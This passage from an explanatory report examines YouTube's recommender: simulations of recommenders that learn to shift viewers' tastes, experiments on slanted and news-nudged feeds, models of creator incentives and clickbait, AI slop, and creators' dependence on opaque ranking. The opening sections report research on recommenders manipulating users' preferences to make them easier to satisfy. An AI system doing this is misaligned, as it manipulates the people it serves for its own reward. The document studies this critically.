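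All three teams simulated people whose tastes could change, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender. The simulations therefore show that ordinary learning methods can find and use opportunities for manipulation, but not how often these arise with real viewers. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

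This influence may be weaker on YouTube, because friends, school and the news also shape people's tastes, making the effect of one recommendation months later hard for any algorithm to detect. However, few organisations have more data for detecting it. YouTube could investigate by training two versions of its recommender with different discount factors, showing each to a different group of viewers, and asking both groups over a year or more what they would like to watch.

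### Whether changing tastes is wrong

Books, teachers and radio stations also change people's tastes, and most people are grateful for some of the results. A recommender that prevented all change would keep showing adults what they liked as children. Krueger and colleagues agree that such changes are not bad in themselves, and say they wouldn't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

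This objection defeats the claim that any preference shift is manipulation, but it is weaker against the worry about incentives. A librarian who introduces a child to poetry gains nothing if the child becomes easier to please. A television channel gains from shaping its audience's tastes, so the incentive isn't new, but the channel broadcasts the same programme to everyone and somebody has to choose it. A recommender can adjust its influence to each viewer without anyone at the company choosing the change or even knowing about it.

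It is hard to say which changes in viewers' tastes and opinions are illegitimate. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos but would come to love them if he did. A system that counts his reaction at each moment loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that, so its total is positive from the third video on, and Bob is truly pleased with the result. Most people would approve of the same scores if the videos were about something admirable, so the scores alone can't show whether a change is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

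| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The viewer at each moment | Rewards creating tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| The viewer at the end | Approves of any change that leaves the viewer pleased |
| The viewer at the start | Can lock people into old tastes, or push them towards an ambition they will hate once they achieve it |
| The viewer as they would have become without the system | Cannot improve on that, and can still allow unwanted influence |
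| The viewer at each moment, provided that tastes develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The viewer at the next step only | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One version of the viewer that somebody has declared to be the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every possible version, all of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

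Two of these rows depend on knowing how tastes would have developed without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used random recommendations as a stand-in. That would make little sense on YouTube, because it has billions of uploads that hardly anyone watches, and a random feed of them would mainly lead people to close the app.

The criteria fail as general rules but can still help with ordinary cases. The man who took up chess had no objection beforehand and is glad afterwards, so the change is acceptable under almost every criterion. Bob's earlier self objects, and his later self is pleased only because of the change. Such a conflict is a reasonable warning sign. A platform could look for it by asking people which subjects they would not want to be drawn into, then checking a year later whether it had drawn them in.

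### Slanted recommendations and political opinions

Tastes and opinions can change separately. A viewer may start wanting to watch videos about gun rights without changing their mind about gun laws. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations affect opinions by building a copy of YouTube and running four experiments on it, with 8,883 people in total.

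In the first three experiments, Americans answered questions about either gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they watched a video on the subject and then chose up to four more, each time from four real YouTube suggestions. For a randomly chosen half, three of the four suggestions shared the slant of the video they had just seen, while the others got an even split. People could skip a video after 30 seconds, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. Afterwards they answered the questions again, and the researchers placed their views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

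The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Liberals' choices were 6 percentage points more liberal than with balanced suggestions, and conservatives' choices were 12 points more conservative. Total viewing time also changed in some groups. In one study, moderates who started with a liberal video on the minimum wage stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted suggestions. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video on guns left 4.9 minutes sooner.

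Participants' opinions hardly changed. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and most comparisons found none. Both exceptions were in the third study, where slanted suggestions made conservatives more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who began with a conservative video by 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants did not choose their videos. The researchers instead assigned them a sequence on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. They conclude that across all four studies, changing the recommendations had no substantial effect on political attitudes.

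This is good evidence that an evening of slanted suggestions does not radicalise people. Most persuasion experiments are much shorter. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable studies in one leading journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds.

But the experiment only slightly changed what people saw. A change of 6 to 12 percentage points across four choices is between a quarter and a half of one video per person. The starting video had a larger effect. Among moderates who chose freely after the first video, those who started with a conservative one ended up with noticeably different opinions from those who started with a liberal one. The gap was two or three times the smallest effect of the suggestions that the studies could detect. So videos can change people's opinions within half an hour, even if slanting one more suggestion in every four has little effect.

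Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small number of susceptible people. A shift of 0.03 would matter a good deal if it built up over many sessions, but not if it wore off by the next morning. They also studied only two issues, both familiar to most Americans, and suspect that opinions on less prominent subjects may be easier to change. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), lists an unrestricted grant from Meta among its sources of funding. The team registered its plans in advance, which limits how far any funder's interests could have shaped the analysis.

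### Nudging YouTube towards news

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) ran a longer experiment on YouTube itself, reported in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. They recruited 2,142 frequent users in the United States and analysed data from the 1,188 who stayed active enough. For four weeks, a browser extension recorded what YouTube recommended and what participants watched.

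During the second and third weeks, the extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes for one group. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. YouTube's recommender treated these videos as part of each person's viewing history. A second group saw a banner explaining why news matters, and a third saw no change.

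| Hidden-video group | Week 1 | Weeks 2–3 | Week 4, after the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

Changing the recommendations worked, but the banner had no significant effect. However, the banner's readers mostly agreed already that news was important.

In the fourth week, YouTube kept recommending news at the higher rate because its record of these viewers now included news they had never chosen. The viewers went about two-thirds of the way back to their old habits. The recommendations may have changed their tastes a little, or the viewers may just have clicked on what was in front of them. For most of them, the week also fell around Christmas and New Year, when there is less news and less interest in it.

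The nudge also made recommendations more politically balanced. On a scale where positive numbers are right-wing, the average slant of YouTube's recommendations to very conservative viewers fell from 0.35 to 0.24. The average slant of the videos they watched fell from 0.59 to 0.46, so they were still choosing videos well to the right of those YouTube recommended.

Watching more news had no detectable effect on people's political participation, ability to tell true claims from false ones, hostility to the other party or support for democratic norms. Yu and colleagues tested this mainly by comparing people who watched different amounts of news, which gives weaker evidence than comparing the randomly assigned groups. They suggest that two weeks may have been too short.

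They also accept that the project rests on a view about what citizens ought to watch. In terms of the eight criteria, somebody has declared one version of the viewer to be the right one. They defend this by comparing a platform that serves only what people click to a parent who serves ice cream for breakfast. Many adults would object to YouTube acting as their parent, but its present ranking also favours some subjects over others, and viewers didn't choose that either.

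### Changing the tone of a feed

Other researchers have tried changing how hostile a feed is instead of which side it favours. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization (2024)* reports a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter. Changing the position of posts that express hostility towards political opponents altered affective polarisation, which is how warmly or coldly people feel towards the other party's supporters. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert suggests that this helps explain the mixed results of earlier experiments, because adjusting a feed's political balance often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warns that the experiment took place at the most heated stage of the 2024 American election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics, and measured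 only short-term effects.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design feeds that are better for society, also works with the text-heavy platforms Facebook, X and Reddit. Results from such platforms may not carry over to video. Software can judge the hostility of a short post from its words, but in a video much of the hostility may lie in the tone of voice or the editing. Politics also makes up less of what most people see on video platforms. In the first week of the YouTube experiment, news made up about 4% of the videos people watched and other political videos about 11%, so a re-ranking system would have much less political content to reorder. But half an hour with one angry political commentator might affect a viewer more than a few angry posts. It would take a test on YouTube or TikTok to find out which of these two differences matters more.

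### Who gains an audience

Recommendations can affect public debate without changing anybody's opinion. While the hidden videos were playing, the share of people's viewing that went to news quadrupled. If YouTube produced even part of that increase for all its users, news channels would have far more viewers and more money for reporting.

Audits suggest that the present system favours large, established channels within politics. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of 800 political channels by Ledwich and Zaitsev, who found that YouTube's recommendations gave extra views to mainstream media and politically neutral content rather than to extremists. A second study in the survey also found that recommendations favoured popular and mainstream videos, and that successive recommendations tended to move from sad videos to happier ones. Yu and colleagues cite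 an audit in which recommendations led viewers away from news and towards entertainment. These findings are compatible, since recommendations may favour mainstream news over fringe politics and still favour entertainment over news.

Luck may also play a part in who becomes prominent. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 users who reacted to posts at random, so no post was better than any other. When the feed ranked posts by popularity, early reactions still predicted later exposure almost perfectly, and a few posts got most of the attention. When it matched users with others who had similar histories, nearly every post and every creator stayed in circulation. The simulation shows how an accidental lead can grow, but not how often this happens on YouTube, because it imitates sites like X and Bluesky and real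 video recommenders combine both approaches.

Researchers know much less about how news and political channels adapt. If angry titles keep people watching longer, a broadcaster might change its coverage for everyone, including people who never open YouTube. These experiments, like ordinary A/B tests, reached too few viewers to detect such a change. A platform could test for it by changing how it ranks news in some countries and not others for a year, while outside researchers compared what the channels in each country published.

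## What ranking rewards creators for making

A recommender can choose only from what creators upload, and creators tend to make more of what it rewards. When YouTube ranked by clicks, the reply girls filmed videos that had little purpose except to attract clicks. A new ranking rule reorders the existing videos at once, then gradually changes which videos creators make. Ordinary A/B tests miss the second effect, so researchers have mostly studied it with mathematical models.

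### A creator with two ways to win attention

Suppose a creator can put effort into quality, *q*, or into attention tricks, *g*, such as a misleading title or a payoff that she keeps postponing. Each kind of effort gets more expensive the further she takes it, so her total cost is *q*² + *g*². Both raise engagement, and the platform rewards each unit of engagement with *a*. Viewers gain from quality and lose from tricks:

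Creator's profit = *a*(*q* + *g*) − *q*² − *g*²

Viewers' gain = *q* − *g*

A small increase in quality earns the creator *a* per unit and costs her 2*q* per unit, so she stops at *q* = *a*/2. The same calculation gives *g* = *a*/2. Viewers gain nothing, even though she put work into quality.

If the platform rewards satisfaction alone, *a*(*q* − *g*), tricks take effort and reduce her reward. She sets *g* to zero and still chooses *q* = *a*/2, so viewers gain *a*/2. The platform can also mix the two rewards. The table shows the results when *a* is 4.

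| Share of pay based on satisfaction | Quality | Tricks | Viewers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 25% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Basing pay equally on engagement and satisfaction is enough to remove the tricks here, because each trick lowers satisfaction by as much as it raises engagement. If surveys detected only half the harm from tricks, satisfaction would need to determine two-thirds of the pay.

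When the creator is paid for engagement, viewers break even only because tricks and quality take the same effort. If tricks took half as much effort, the creator would use twice as many and viewers would lose *a*/2. Real viewers would then stop watching, but this model leaves that out.

### Why good videos can have misleading titles

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model a platform where several creators make one video each, and each viewer is shown the most engaging video that they would accept. Creators can raise engagement with less effort by using tricks than by improving quality, but viewers refuse any video that would leave them worse off than if they watched nothing.

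Under these assumptions, if all viewers are alike and tricks take effort, creators who use more tricks also offer more quality. Suppose a viewer gains *q* − *g* + 1 from a video, where *q* is its quality, *g* is the amount of tricks, and 1 is the value of a video made with no effort. A creator who offers no quality can use one unit of tricks before the viewer refuses to watch. To use three units, she must also supply two units of quality. The creators competing hardest for engagement therefore use both tricks and quality, which may be why a carefully researched documentary can have a lurid thumbnail.

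Immorlica and colleagues checked this against survey data on tweets from 1,730 people, using an angry tone as the measure of tricks and likes as the measure of quality. Angrier tweets did get more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in Twitter's ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, because likes are also a form of engagement and people may like a tweet because it is angry.

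In the model, engagement ranking can be worse for viewers than picking at random from the videos they would accept. If tricks take no effort to add, creators keep adding them until viewers are barely willing to watch, and the viewers' gain falls to zero. Under random selection, effort doesn't get a video shown more often, so creators put in none, and each video is worth 1 to the viewer.

This result depends on videos made without effort being worth something to viewers. If they are worth nothing, viewers gain nothing under either engagement ranking or random selection. That case seems closer to YouTube, where hardly anybody wants to watch a typical upload. When viewers differ in how well they tolerate tricks, engagement ranking sometimes does better than random selection and sometimes worse.

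Making tricks harder can also backfire, because if the ranking still rewards them, creators may spend more of their effort on tricks and less on quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could publish their ranking measure, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game it. They also find cases where ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement, because it gives creators a reason to make better videos. Platforms can't observe quality directly, but they could use viewers' survey answers as a rough substitute.

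Platforms may also make bad recommendations deliberately. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, show that a platform funded by advertising can profit from recommending some videos that viewers would be better off without. The exposure encourages creators to produce more, which draws more attention to the platform. Measuring viewers' satisfaction better would not remove this motive.

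### Room for niche and educational channels

The same ranking can also benefit viewers by helping creators with niche subjects reach an audience. Someone who restores antique clocks would struggle to get a television series, but a recommender can find the few thousand people around the world who would watch every episode.

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) analyses when creators specialise. In its model, the platform shows each viewer the video that best matches their tastes, taking quality into account. Suppose half the audience cares only about cooking and half only about chess. A video that scores *x* with cooking viewers and *y* with chess viewers costs (*x*² + *y*²) to the power β/2 to make, where β measures how steeply costs rise as scores increase. The table compares one video that scores 1 with both groups and two videos that each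 score 1 with a different group.

| β | Cost of one video for both groups | Cost of two specialised videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

When β is above 2, pleasing everyone costs more than serving each group separately, and creators specialise regardless of how many are competing. If they all make the same kind of video, competition removes their profits, whereas specialists face fewer direct rivals and can make money.

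The recommender's settings also affect what creators are rewarded for making. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth et al., 2022) assumes that all videos are equally good and that creators choose only whom to appeal to. In the model, the chance that the system shows a viewer a particular video is proportional to e^(match/τ), where match is how well the video suits the viewer. A higher τ makes recommendations more random, as when a platform tries out unproven videos.

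Suppose nine creators make general videos that have a match score of 0.71 with both cooks and chess players. A tenth creator can make the same kind of video, or make a chess video that scores 1 with the chess players and 0 with the cooks.

| τ | Tenth creator's exposure with a general video | With a chess video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 34% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

The chess video more than triples her audience when recommendations are precise. When they are more random, the system shows it too often to cooks and too rarely to chess players, so she does better with a general video. Hron and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated creators using real data on film ratings and music listening. They propose that platforms run such simulations before launching a new ranking, to see what it would encourage creators to make.

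Engineers usually expect more experimentation to help unusual videos. This may still hold for a new chess channel, because the model assumes that the recommender can already identify which viewers each video suits. It also assumes that creators know what viewers want and can control how the system classifies their videos. YouTube's creators have detailed statistics, but they have to work out the rest by trial and error.

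YouTube's own tests give the counter-case some support. PLUM recommended a wider range of videos than the older model, so better matching can spread exposure more widely, but YouTube hasn't said how many of the additional videos were educational. Serving a niche can also weaken a creator's incentive to make good videos. In one of Immorlica and colleagues' examples, as creators split an audience into ever smaller groups, the effort they put into quality falls towards zero because each can win so few viewers.

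### Length, thumbnails and upload frequency

The models predict that creators will respond to whatever the platform rewards, but it is hard to prove that a particular reward caused a particular change. At Kuaishou, for example, impressions shifted towards longer videos over 11 months. Creators may have been making longer videos, or the recommender may have been choosing more of the long ones.

The effect of advertising rules on video length is easier to isolate than the effect of ranking. YouTube allows advertisement breaks in the middle of a video only above a minimum length, which it lowered from ten minutes to eight in 2020. If creators stretch videos to qualify, unusually many videos should be just over the minimum, and that cluster should have moved from ten minutes to eight after the change. Ranking by watch time would also favour longer videos, but it gives creators no particular reason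 to stop at either length.

The reply girls remain the clearest case of creators adapting titles and thumbnails to a ranking rule. A recent change to the public view count could encourage similar methods. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view as soon as playback begins, whereas long videos previously needed roughly 10 to 30 seconds. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* argues that this rewards videos that are good at attracting clicks and little else. But AIR Media-Tech's *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates* notes that earnings and click-through rates still depend on engaged views. A misleading thumbnail can therefore inflate the public count without earning the creator more from YouTube, although a sponsor who looks only at that count might pay more.

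Creators also have reasons to upload more often. Mario Joos, who runs the company behind the Stokes Twins channel, said that Shorts more than 30 days old suddenly lost views on "dozens of channels" in September 2025. Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads* (2025) reported his data, and Search Engine Journal noted that YouTube had not confirmed any change. If a Short draws a steady audience for 30 days instead of 90, a creator must upload three times as often to get the same views.

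A new payment rule adds to this pressure. From February 2027, a channel will receive a share of Shorts revenue only if it had 10 million qualified views in the previous 90 days, according to PPC Land's *YouTube cuts Shorts pay for channels under 10M views from February 2027*. YouTube will check this every month, but until now creators had to pass the Shorts threshold only once. A channel could qualify with ten Shorts that get a million views each, or with 1,000 that get 10,000 each, which is about 11 a day. The rule rewards either hits or volume, and it is too early to know which creators will choose.

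The move to short video is easier to see, since Shorts now get most of YouTube's views. YouTube also has less reason than before to resist it. In October 2025, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Shorts in the United States earned more revenue per hour watched than traditional advertising on YouTube's other videos, according to PPC Land's *YouTube creators report drops in Shorts viewership after September algorithm change*. Ranking and payment only partly explain the move, because TikTok had already shown that many viewers like this kind of feed.

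### How deep the recommended videos are

*Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recommenders favour shallow videos. A language model used captions, categories and transcripts to rate about 150,000 short videos from 0 to 6 for how far each one develops its subject. A dance clip might score 0, a demonstration of a method 3, and a video that builds a general principle 6. On a test set, the model's scores matched human ratings exactly 78% of the time.

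The researchers then trained 13 recommenders on a week of viewing by 10,000 people and compared their top 20 picks with random selection. They expressed average depth as a percentage of the maximum.

| Dataset | 13 recommenders | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6.7–7.6% | 6.6% |
| Smaller sample | 6.2–8.1% | 6.9% |

The recommenders predicted which videos people would engage with far better than chance, but the videos they picked hardly differed in depth from a random selection. On the full dataset, all 13 picked slightly deeper videos than chance would, so the figures don't support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that these systems consistently prefer shallow videos. It is more accurate to say that nearly all the available videos were shallow and the recommenders did little to find the exceptions. An average of 7% is about 0.4 on the six-point scale, although the true figure may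 be somewhat higher because videos without enough information to rate counted as 0.

A comparison with random selection also cannot show whether ranking made the videos shallow in the first place. The random picks came from videos that users of a real platform had already interacted with, so years of ranking may have influenced what creators made and what those users saw. The 13 recommenders were academic models tested on stored data, and YouTube's or TikTok's systems might choose differently.

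### AI slop

Generative AI makes the creator's problem worse because another video costs almost nothing to make. "AI slop" is a common name for low-effort video mass-produced this way. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up figures from six providers of video generators to get about 6.2 billion videos a year, including 3.8 billion from Grok Imagine. The total is about a fifth of the number of videos in YouTube's entire catalogue, although most may never be published, and some of those that are will be good.

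The most widely quoted measurements of slop come from Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software. It opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts in the feed. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reports that 104 of them, or 21%, were AI-generated. *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025) describes the same 104 as "AI slop", but a video can be AI-generated without being low-effort. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a later Kapwing study put slop at 59% of what TikTok showed new accounts.

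Children's videos were the category worst affected by AI slop on TikTok, followed by science and education, according to Monitor's *TikTok kaže trikrat več UI-brozge kot YouTube*. People had made only three of 100 videos under #cartoonkids, according to The News International's *60% of TikTok's feed is now AI slop, report finds* (2026). This weakens the hope that ranking will help educational channels, because a child looking for a science video may find mostly imitations.

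These figures describe new accounts, and someone with years of viewing history may see much less slop or much more. They also lack a baseline, so they can't show whether the algorithm amplifies slop. Kapwing acknowledges that only Google can say whether the YouTube result comes from the algorithm or from the number of such videos people upload. The order of the videos suggests that the algorithm played a part. The first 16 Shorts contained no AI-generated videos, which would happen only about 2% of the time if each had an independent 21% chance of being one. The feed therefore probably changed during the test, perhaps in response to what the account watched.

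### What makes slop profitable

Suppose a studio spends £500 on a video that earns £600, for a profit of £100. Someone with a video generator also spends £500, making 1,000 videos at 50p each. Of these, 990 earn nothing and ten earn £100 each, for a profit of £500. The recommender helps by testing all 1,000 on viewers and finding the ten that hold their attention.

Kapwing looked at the top 100 channels in each country, 15,000 in total, and found 278 that posted only slop. Down reports that these channels had more than 63 billion views and earned about $117 million a year, an average of roughly $420,000 each. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) describes channels that use AI to make up stories about the collapse of Democratic-run states and get huge numbers of views.

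Critics disagree about how much platforms are to blame for AI slop. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) argues that platforms fund it through payments to creators while building their own AI video tools. Creative Bloq argues that a mediocre AI video on YouTube "just adds another shelf to the shop", whereas on music services subscribers' money goes into a shared pool and every AI-generated song takes a share from real artists.

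That comparison is weak for Shorts, whose creators also share a pool of advertising revenue, so an AI-generated Short takes money from other creators much as an AI-generated song does. YouTube also has paying subscribers, who may cancel if their feeds get worse. But it earns more from advertising than from subscriptions, so it can still make money from slop that people watch without enjoying.

### YouTube's rules and the October 2026 change

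Mohan listed managing AI slop among his priorities for 2026. YouTube's policy on inauthentic content covers mass-produced, low-quality videos, and the company has removed whole channels under it. According to Creative Bloq, YouTube listed three kinds of video in July that cannot earn money: generic and repetitive content, "off-putting" or emotionally manipulative content, and AI personas.

*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and is testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop. A New York Times story, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), says Google researchers described removing 130,000 low-quality channels in six months. These figures don't show how much slop remains. Mistakes also do more harm when the penalty is removal,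 and people who make their own videos without showing their faces say the crackdown penalises them too.

Creators must disclose realistic AI content, and since 27 May 2026 YouTube may add the label itself, AIR Media-Tech reports. Creative Bloq's complaint that viewers get no label or warning is therefore overstated, though a cartoon may not count as realistic. Creative Bloq also objects that YouTube mostly acts against slop after millions of people have watched it. Labels give viewers information, but YouTube says that a label alone changes neither recommendations nor earnings.

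On 1 October 2026, YouTube announced that the Shorts feed will give more priority to original videos and show fewer from channels that mainly repost other people's work "without significant changes". YouTube judges the whole channel and gave neither a threshold nor a start date (Rijo, 2026, *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*). Commentary, distinctive editing or storytelling can make borrowed material acceptable, but minor technical edits and templates cannot. Creators who cut Shorts from their own long videos should be unaffected, according to *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts* (Oberoi, 2026).

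In the small model, this lowers the reward for one kind of trick, which should work better than making the trick harder and leaving the reward in place. But it only deals with copying, and much slop is original in the sense that nobody has uploaded that exact video before. If a channel generates a new talking cat every hour, YouTube would have to catch it under the inauthentic-content policy or rank it lower because viewers say they don't like it. Some reposting channels may also turn to video generators, which can supply original footage for less than it costs to add worthwhile commentary.

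## Creators' dependence on a system they cannot see

Most of a channel's audience arrives through recommendations. Creators who want to make what the ranking rewards have to guess what that is, and they can lose their living if they guess wrong. A channel's reach can also change sharply when the creator has changed nothing, and the creator cannot check the cause.

### From impressions to income

Suppose a woodworking channel gets 4 million impressions a month from recommendations. Viewers click on 5% of them, which gives 200,000 views, and search and links from other websites bring another 50,000. The creator keeps 55% of the £8 that advertisements earn per 1,000 views, or £4.40, and a sponsor pays another £10 per 1,000 views. An editor and a workshop cost the creator £2,000 a month. Impressions from recommendations then fall by 40%, to 2.4 million a month.

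| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 4,000,000 | 2,400,000 | −40% |
| All views | 250,000 | 170,000 | −32% |
| Advertising income | £1,100 | £748 | −32% |
| Sponsorship | £2,500 | £1,700 | −32% |
| Costs | £2,000 | £2,000 | 0% |
| Left for the creator | £1,600 | £448 | −72% |

Search traffic softens the fall in views, but the effect of that fall on the creator's take-home income more than doubles because the creator's costs are fixed. The loss would be smaller if the recommender first cut the impressions least likely to be clicked, because viewers would click on a larger share of those that remained.

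Sponsorship income may also fall later than views do. *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* (Geerling, 2025) reports that sponsors base their offers to Geerling on figures such as average views per 90 days across his last 10 or 30 videos. A bad month can therefore lower the offers he receives for some time after his audience has returned.

### Gossip, insecurity and burnout

Researchers use the term "folk theory" for an explanation that people build from experience of a system they cannot inspect. *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (Bishop, 2019) examines how British beauty vloggers build such theories together. Bishop followed more than 30 of them online between 2015 and 2018, and interviewed ten vloggers and nine people in related jobs, including talent agents.

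The vloggers compared notes about sudden changes in their reach. One of them, Amy, got her information mostly from "disgruntled friends and acquaintances", because YouTube tended to say that nothing was happening. The Internet Creators Guild collected such observations in a "Platform Changelog" for its members, who paid $75 to $500 a year. Many of the vloggers could not afford to join.

These theories affect what people upload even when they are wrong. Bishop found that gossip encouraged vloggers to post often and to make conventionally feminine beauty videos, in the belief that both would help them on YouTube. Once most creators in a field follow the same advice, it is hard to tell what would happen to someone who ignored it. It is still sensible for creators to pool observations about a system they cannot see, since a dozen creators who lose views on the same day can learn something by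 comparing notes that none of them could have learned alone.

*The Nested Precarities of Creative Labor on Social Media* examines the insecurity of creators' work through interviews with 30 aspiring and professional creators on YouTube, TikTok and three other platforms. It describes unpredictable visibility at three levels: markets, industries, and a platform's features and algorithms. A beauty vlogger would notice the same drop in income whether shoppers had less money, brands now preferred a different kind of influencer, or the ranking had changed.

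*We're All Told Not to Put Our Eggs in One Basket* (Glatt, 2022) reports on research among influencers in London and Los Angeles that began in 2017. Glatt interviewed 30 London creators, attended industry events and meetings of small YouTubers, and started her own channel. She found that stress and burnout were common in most creators' working lives, and that creators tied their self-worth to their metrics.

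Interviews like these can show how the pressure works, but not how many creators burn out or whether they do so more often than other freelancers. Glatt points out that insecure work and long hours were normal in the creative industries before YouTube existed, and argues that platforms have made both worse. Karlsson's *Here, There, or Everywhere?*, based on interviews with 23 creative freelancers, is less gloomy and emphasises their ability to manage the risks by working across several platforms. This makes them less dependent on any one recommender, but they then have to learn how several work and keep posting content for each.

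YouTube advises creators to put quality before frequency. On its help page about recommendations, it says that breaks are healthy and that "the algorithm doesn't penalize creators" for taking them. But it also warns there that frequently posting videos viewers don't respond to can, over time, affect a channel's overall performance. Creators may reasonably read this as a reason to worry about every upload.

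Creators can lose income by taking a break even if it does not affect how their videos are recommended. When older Shorts seemed to lose their audience in September 2025, the creator Tim Chesney complained that this "pushes the creator to produce more instead of better", according to Tubefilter. The payment rules will add to this pressure from February 2027, when a channel will need 10 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days to earn anything from Shorts. If a channel normally gets 12 million in that period, all from new uploads, a 30-day break would reduce its total to 8 million, too few to qualify.

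### The advertising withdrawals of 2017

In early 2017, some companies found their advertisements running next to offensive videos and withdrew their spending from YouTube. Creators then complained of "demonetisation", the removal of advertisements from a video or channel. Many said YouTube's software had wrongly judged harmless videos unsuitable for advertisers.

In April, YouTube stopped showing advertisements on channels with fewer than 10,000 views in total. According to Fortune (2017), YouTube said the threshold gave it time to check whether a channel followed its rules, with "minimal impact on our aspiring creators". At the woodworking channel's rate, 10,000 views would earn £44, so a beginner lost little directly. But the threshold did not help established creators who thought YouTube had misjudged their videos.

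These creators could see their income fall, but not how much of the fall came from YouTube's decisions. If a channel's advertising income drops by a third while its views hold steady, a third of those views may no longer carry advertisements, or advertisers may be paying a third less per view. The recommender may not have caused either change, because a video can lose its advertisements without losing its audience.

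### The missing views of 2025

In mid-August 2025, many YouTubers saw their views drop, some by as much as half. The gaming critic Skill Up said views fell about 30% on his channel and others, and Jacob Geller heard about the same problem from about 12 creators, according to PPC Land. Some concluded that YouTube had changed its algorithm. Others blamed Restricted Mode, an optional filter common in schools and libraries, after the YouTuber Josh Strife Hayes found that it hid 14 of his 30 most recent videos.

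The creators' own figures suggested a different cause. Geerling, who makes videos about computers, lost 40–50% of his views in a month while his revenue, likes and comments held steady. His revenue per view almost doubled, which is consistent with the 82% rise that a 45% fall in views would produce if revenue stayed the same. If nearly half his audience had left, his likes and advertising revenue would probably have fallen too.

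The loss was also confined to computers. PPC Land reported that at the gaming channel Bellular News, the share of computer and phone views that came from computers fell from 56% in July to 39.3% after 13 August. If phone views stayed level, computer views fell by 49%. Similarly, 9to5Google's *YouTube addresses lower view counts* reported that Hayes's views fell by around 50% on computers and held steady on phones, tablets and televisions.

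Creators eventually found the likely cause in a public, volunteer-maintained list of web requests for ad blockers to block. On 11 August, the list gained a rule against a request that YouTube's player seems to send when it logs a view. TechRadar's *Google says adblockers caused YouTube views count to drop* reports that the volunteers disabled the rule on 10 September, and that another list had a similar rule from that day until 17 September. By 19 September, Geerling's views from computers were back to about their old level.

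YouTube had said on 14 September that Restricted Mode was not responsible, that its viewership systems were working correctly and that there was "no systemic issue". It suggested that views might have fallen because of the end of summer, competition from other videos, a return to normal after a hit, or ad blockers. Of these, only ad blockers could explain a sudden drop on computers alone. In an update to *YouTube views are down (don't panic)*, Geerling wrote that the @YouTubeInsider account confirmed the link to ad blockers the next day.

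The dates, the devices and the recovery make the ad-blocker explanation very convincing, so the creators who blamed the recommender were probably wrong. Geerling also asked whether YouTube had missed views from Premium subscribers, which are worth more to creators, and whether the recommender had treated the affected videos as less popular than they were. The ad-blocker explanation leaves both questions open. Steady likes and revenue suggest that any such effect was small, but only YouTube could check.

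The affair shows how much opacity contributes to these disputes. Outsiders could date the cause to a single day because the blocking lists are public and record every change, but they could not have done the same for a change to YouTube's ranking.

### The new view count of 2026

In August 2026, YouTube decided to count a view as soon as playback begins. The change affects previews, which start when a viewer hovers over a thumbnail. Previews used to count only after the first few seconds, while clicks still count as they did before (YouTube, 2026). YouTube now calls views counted the old way "engaged views".

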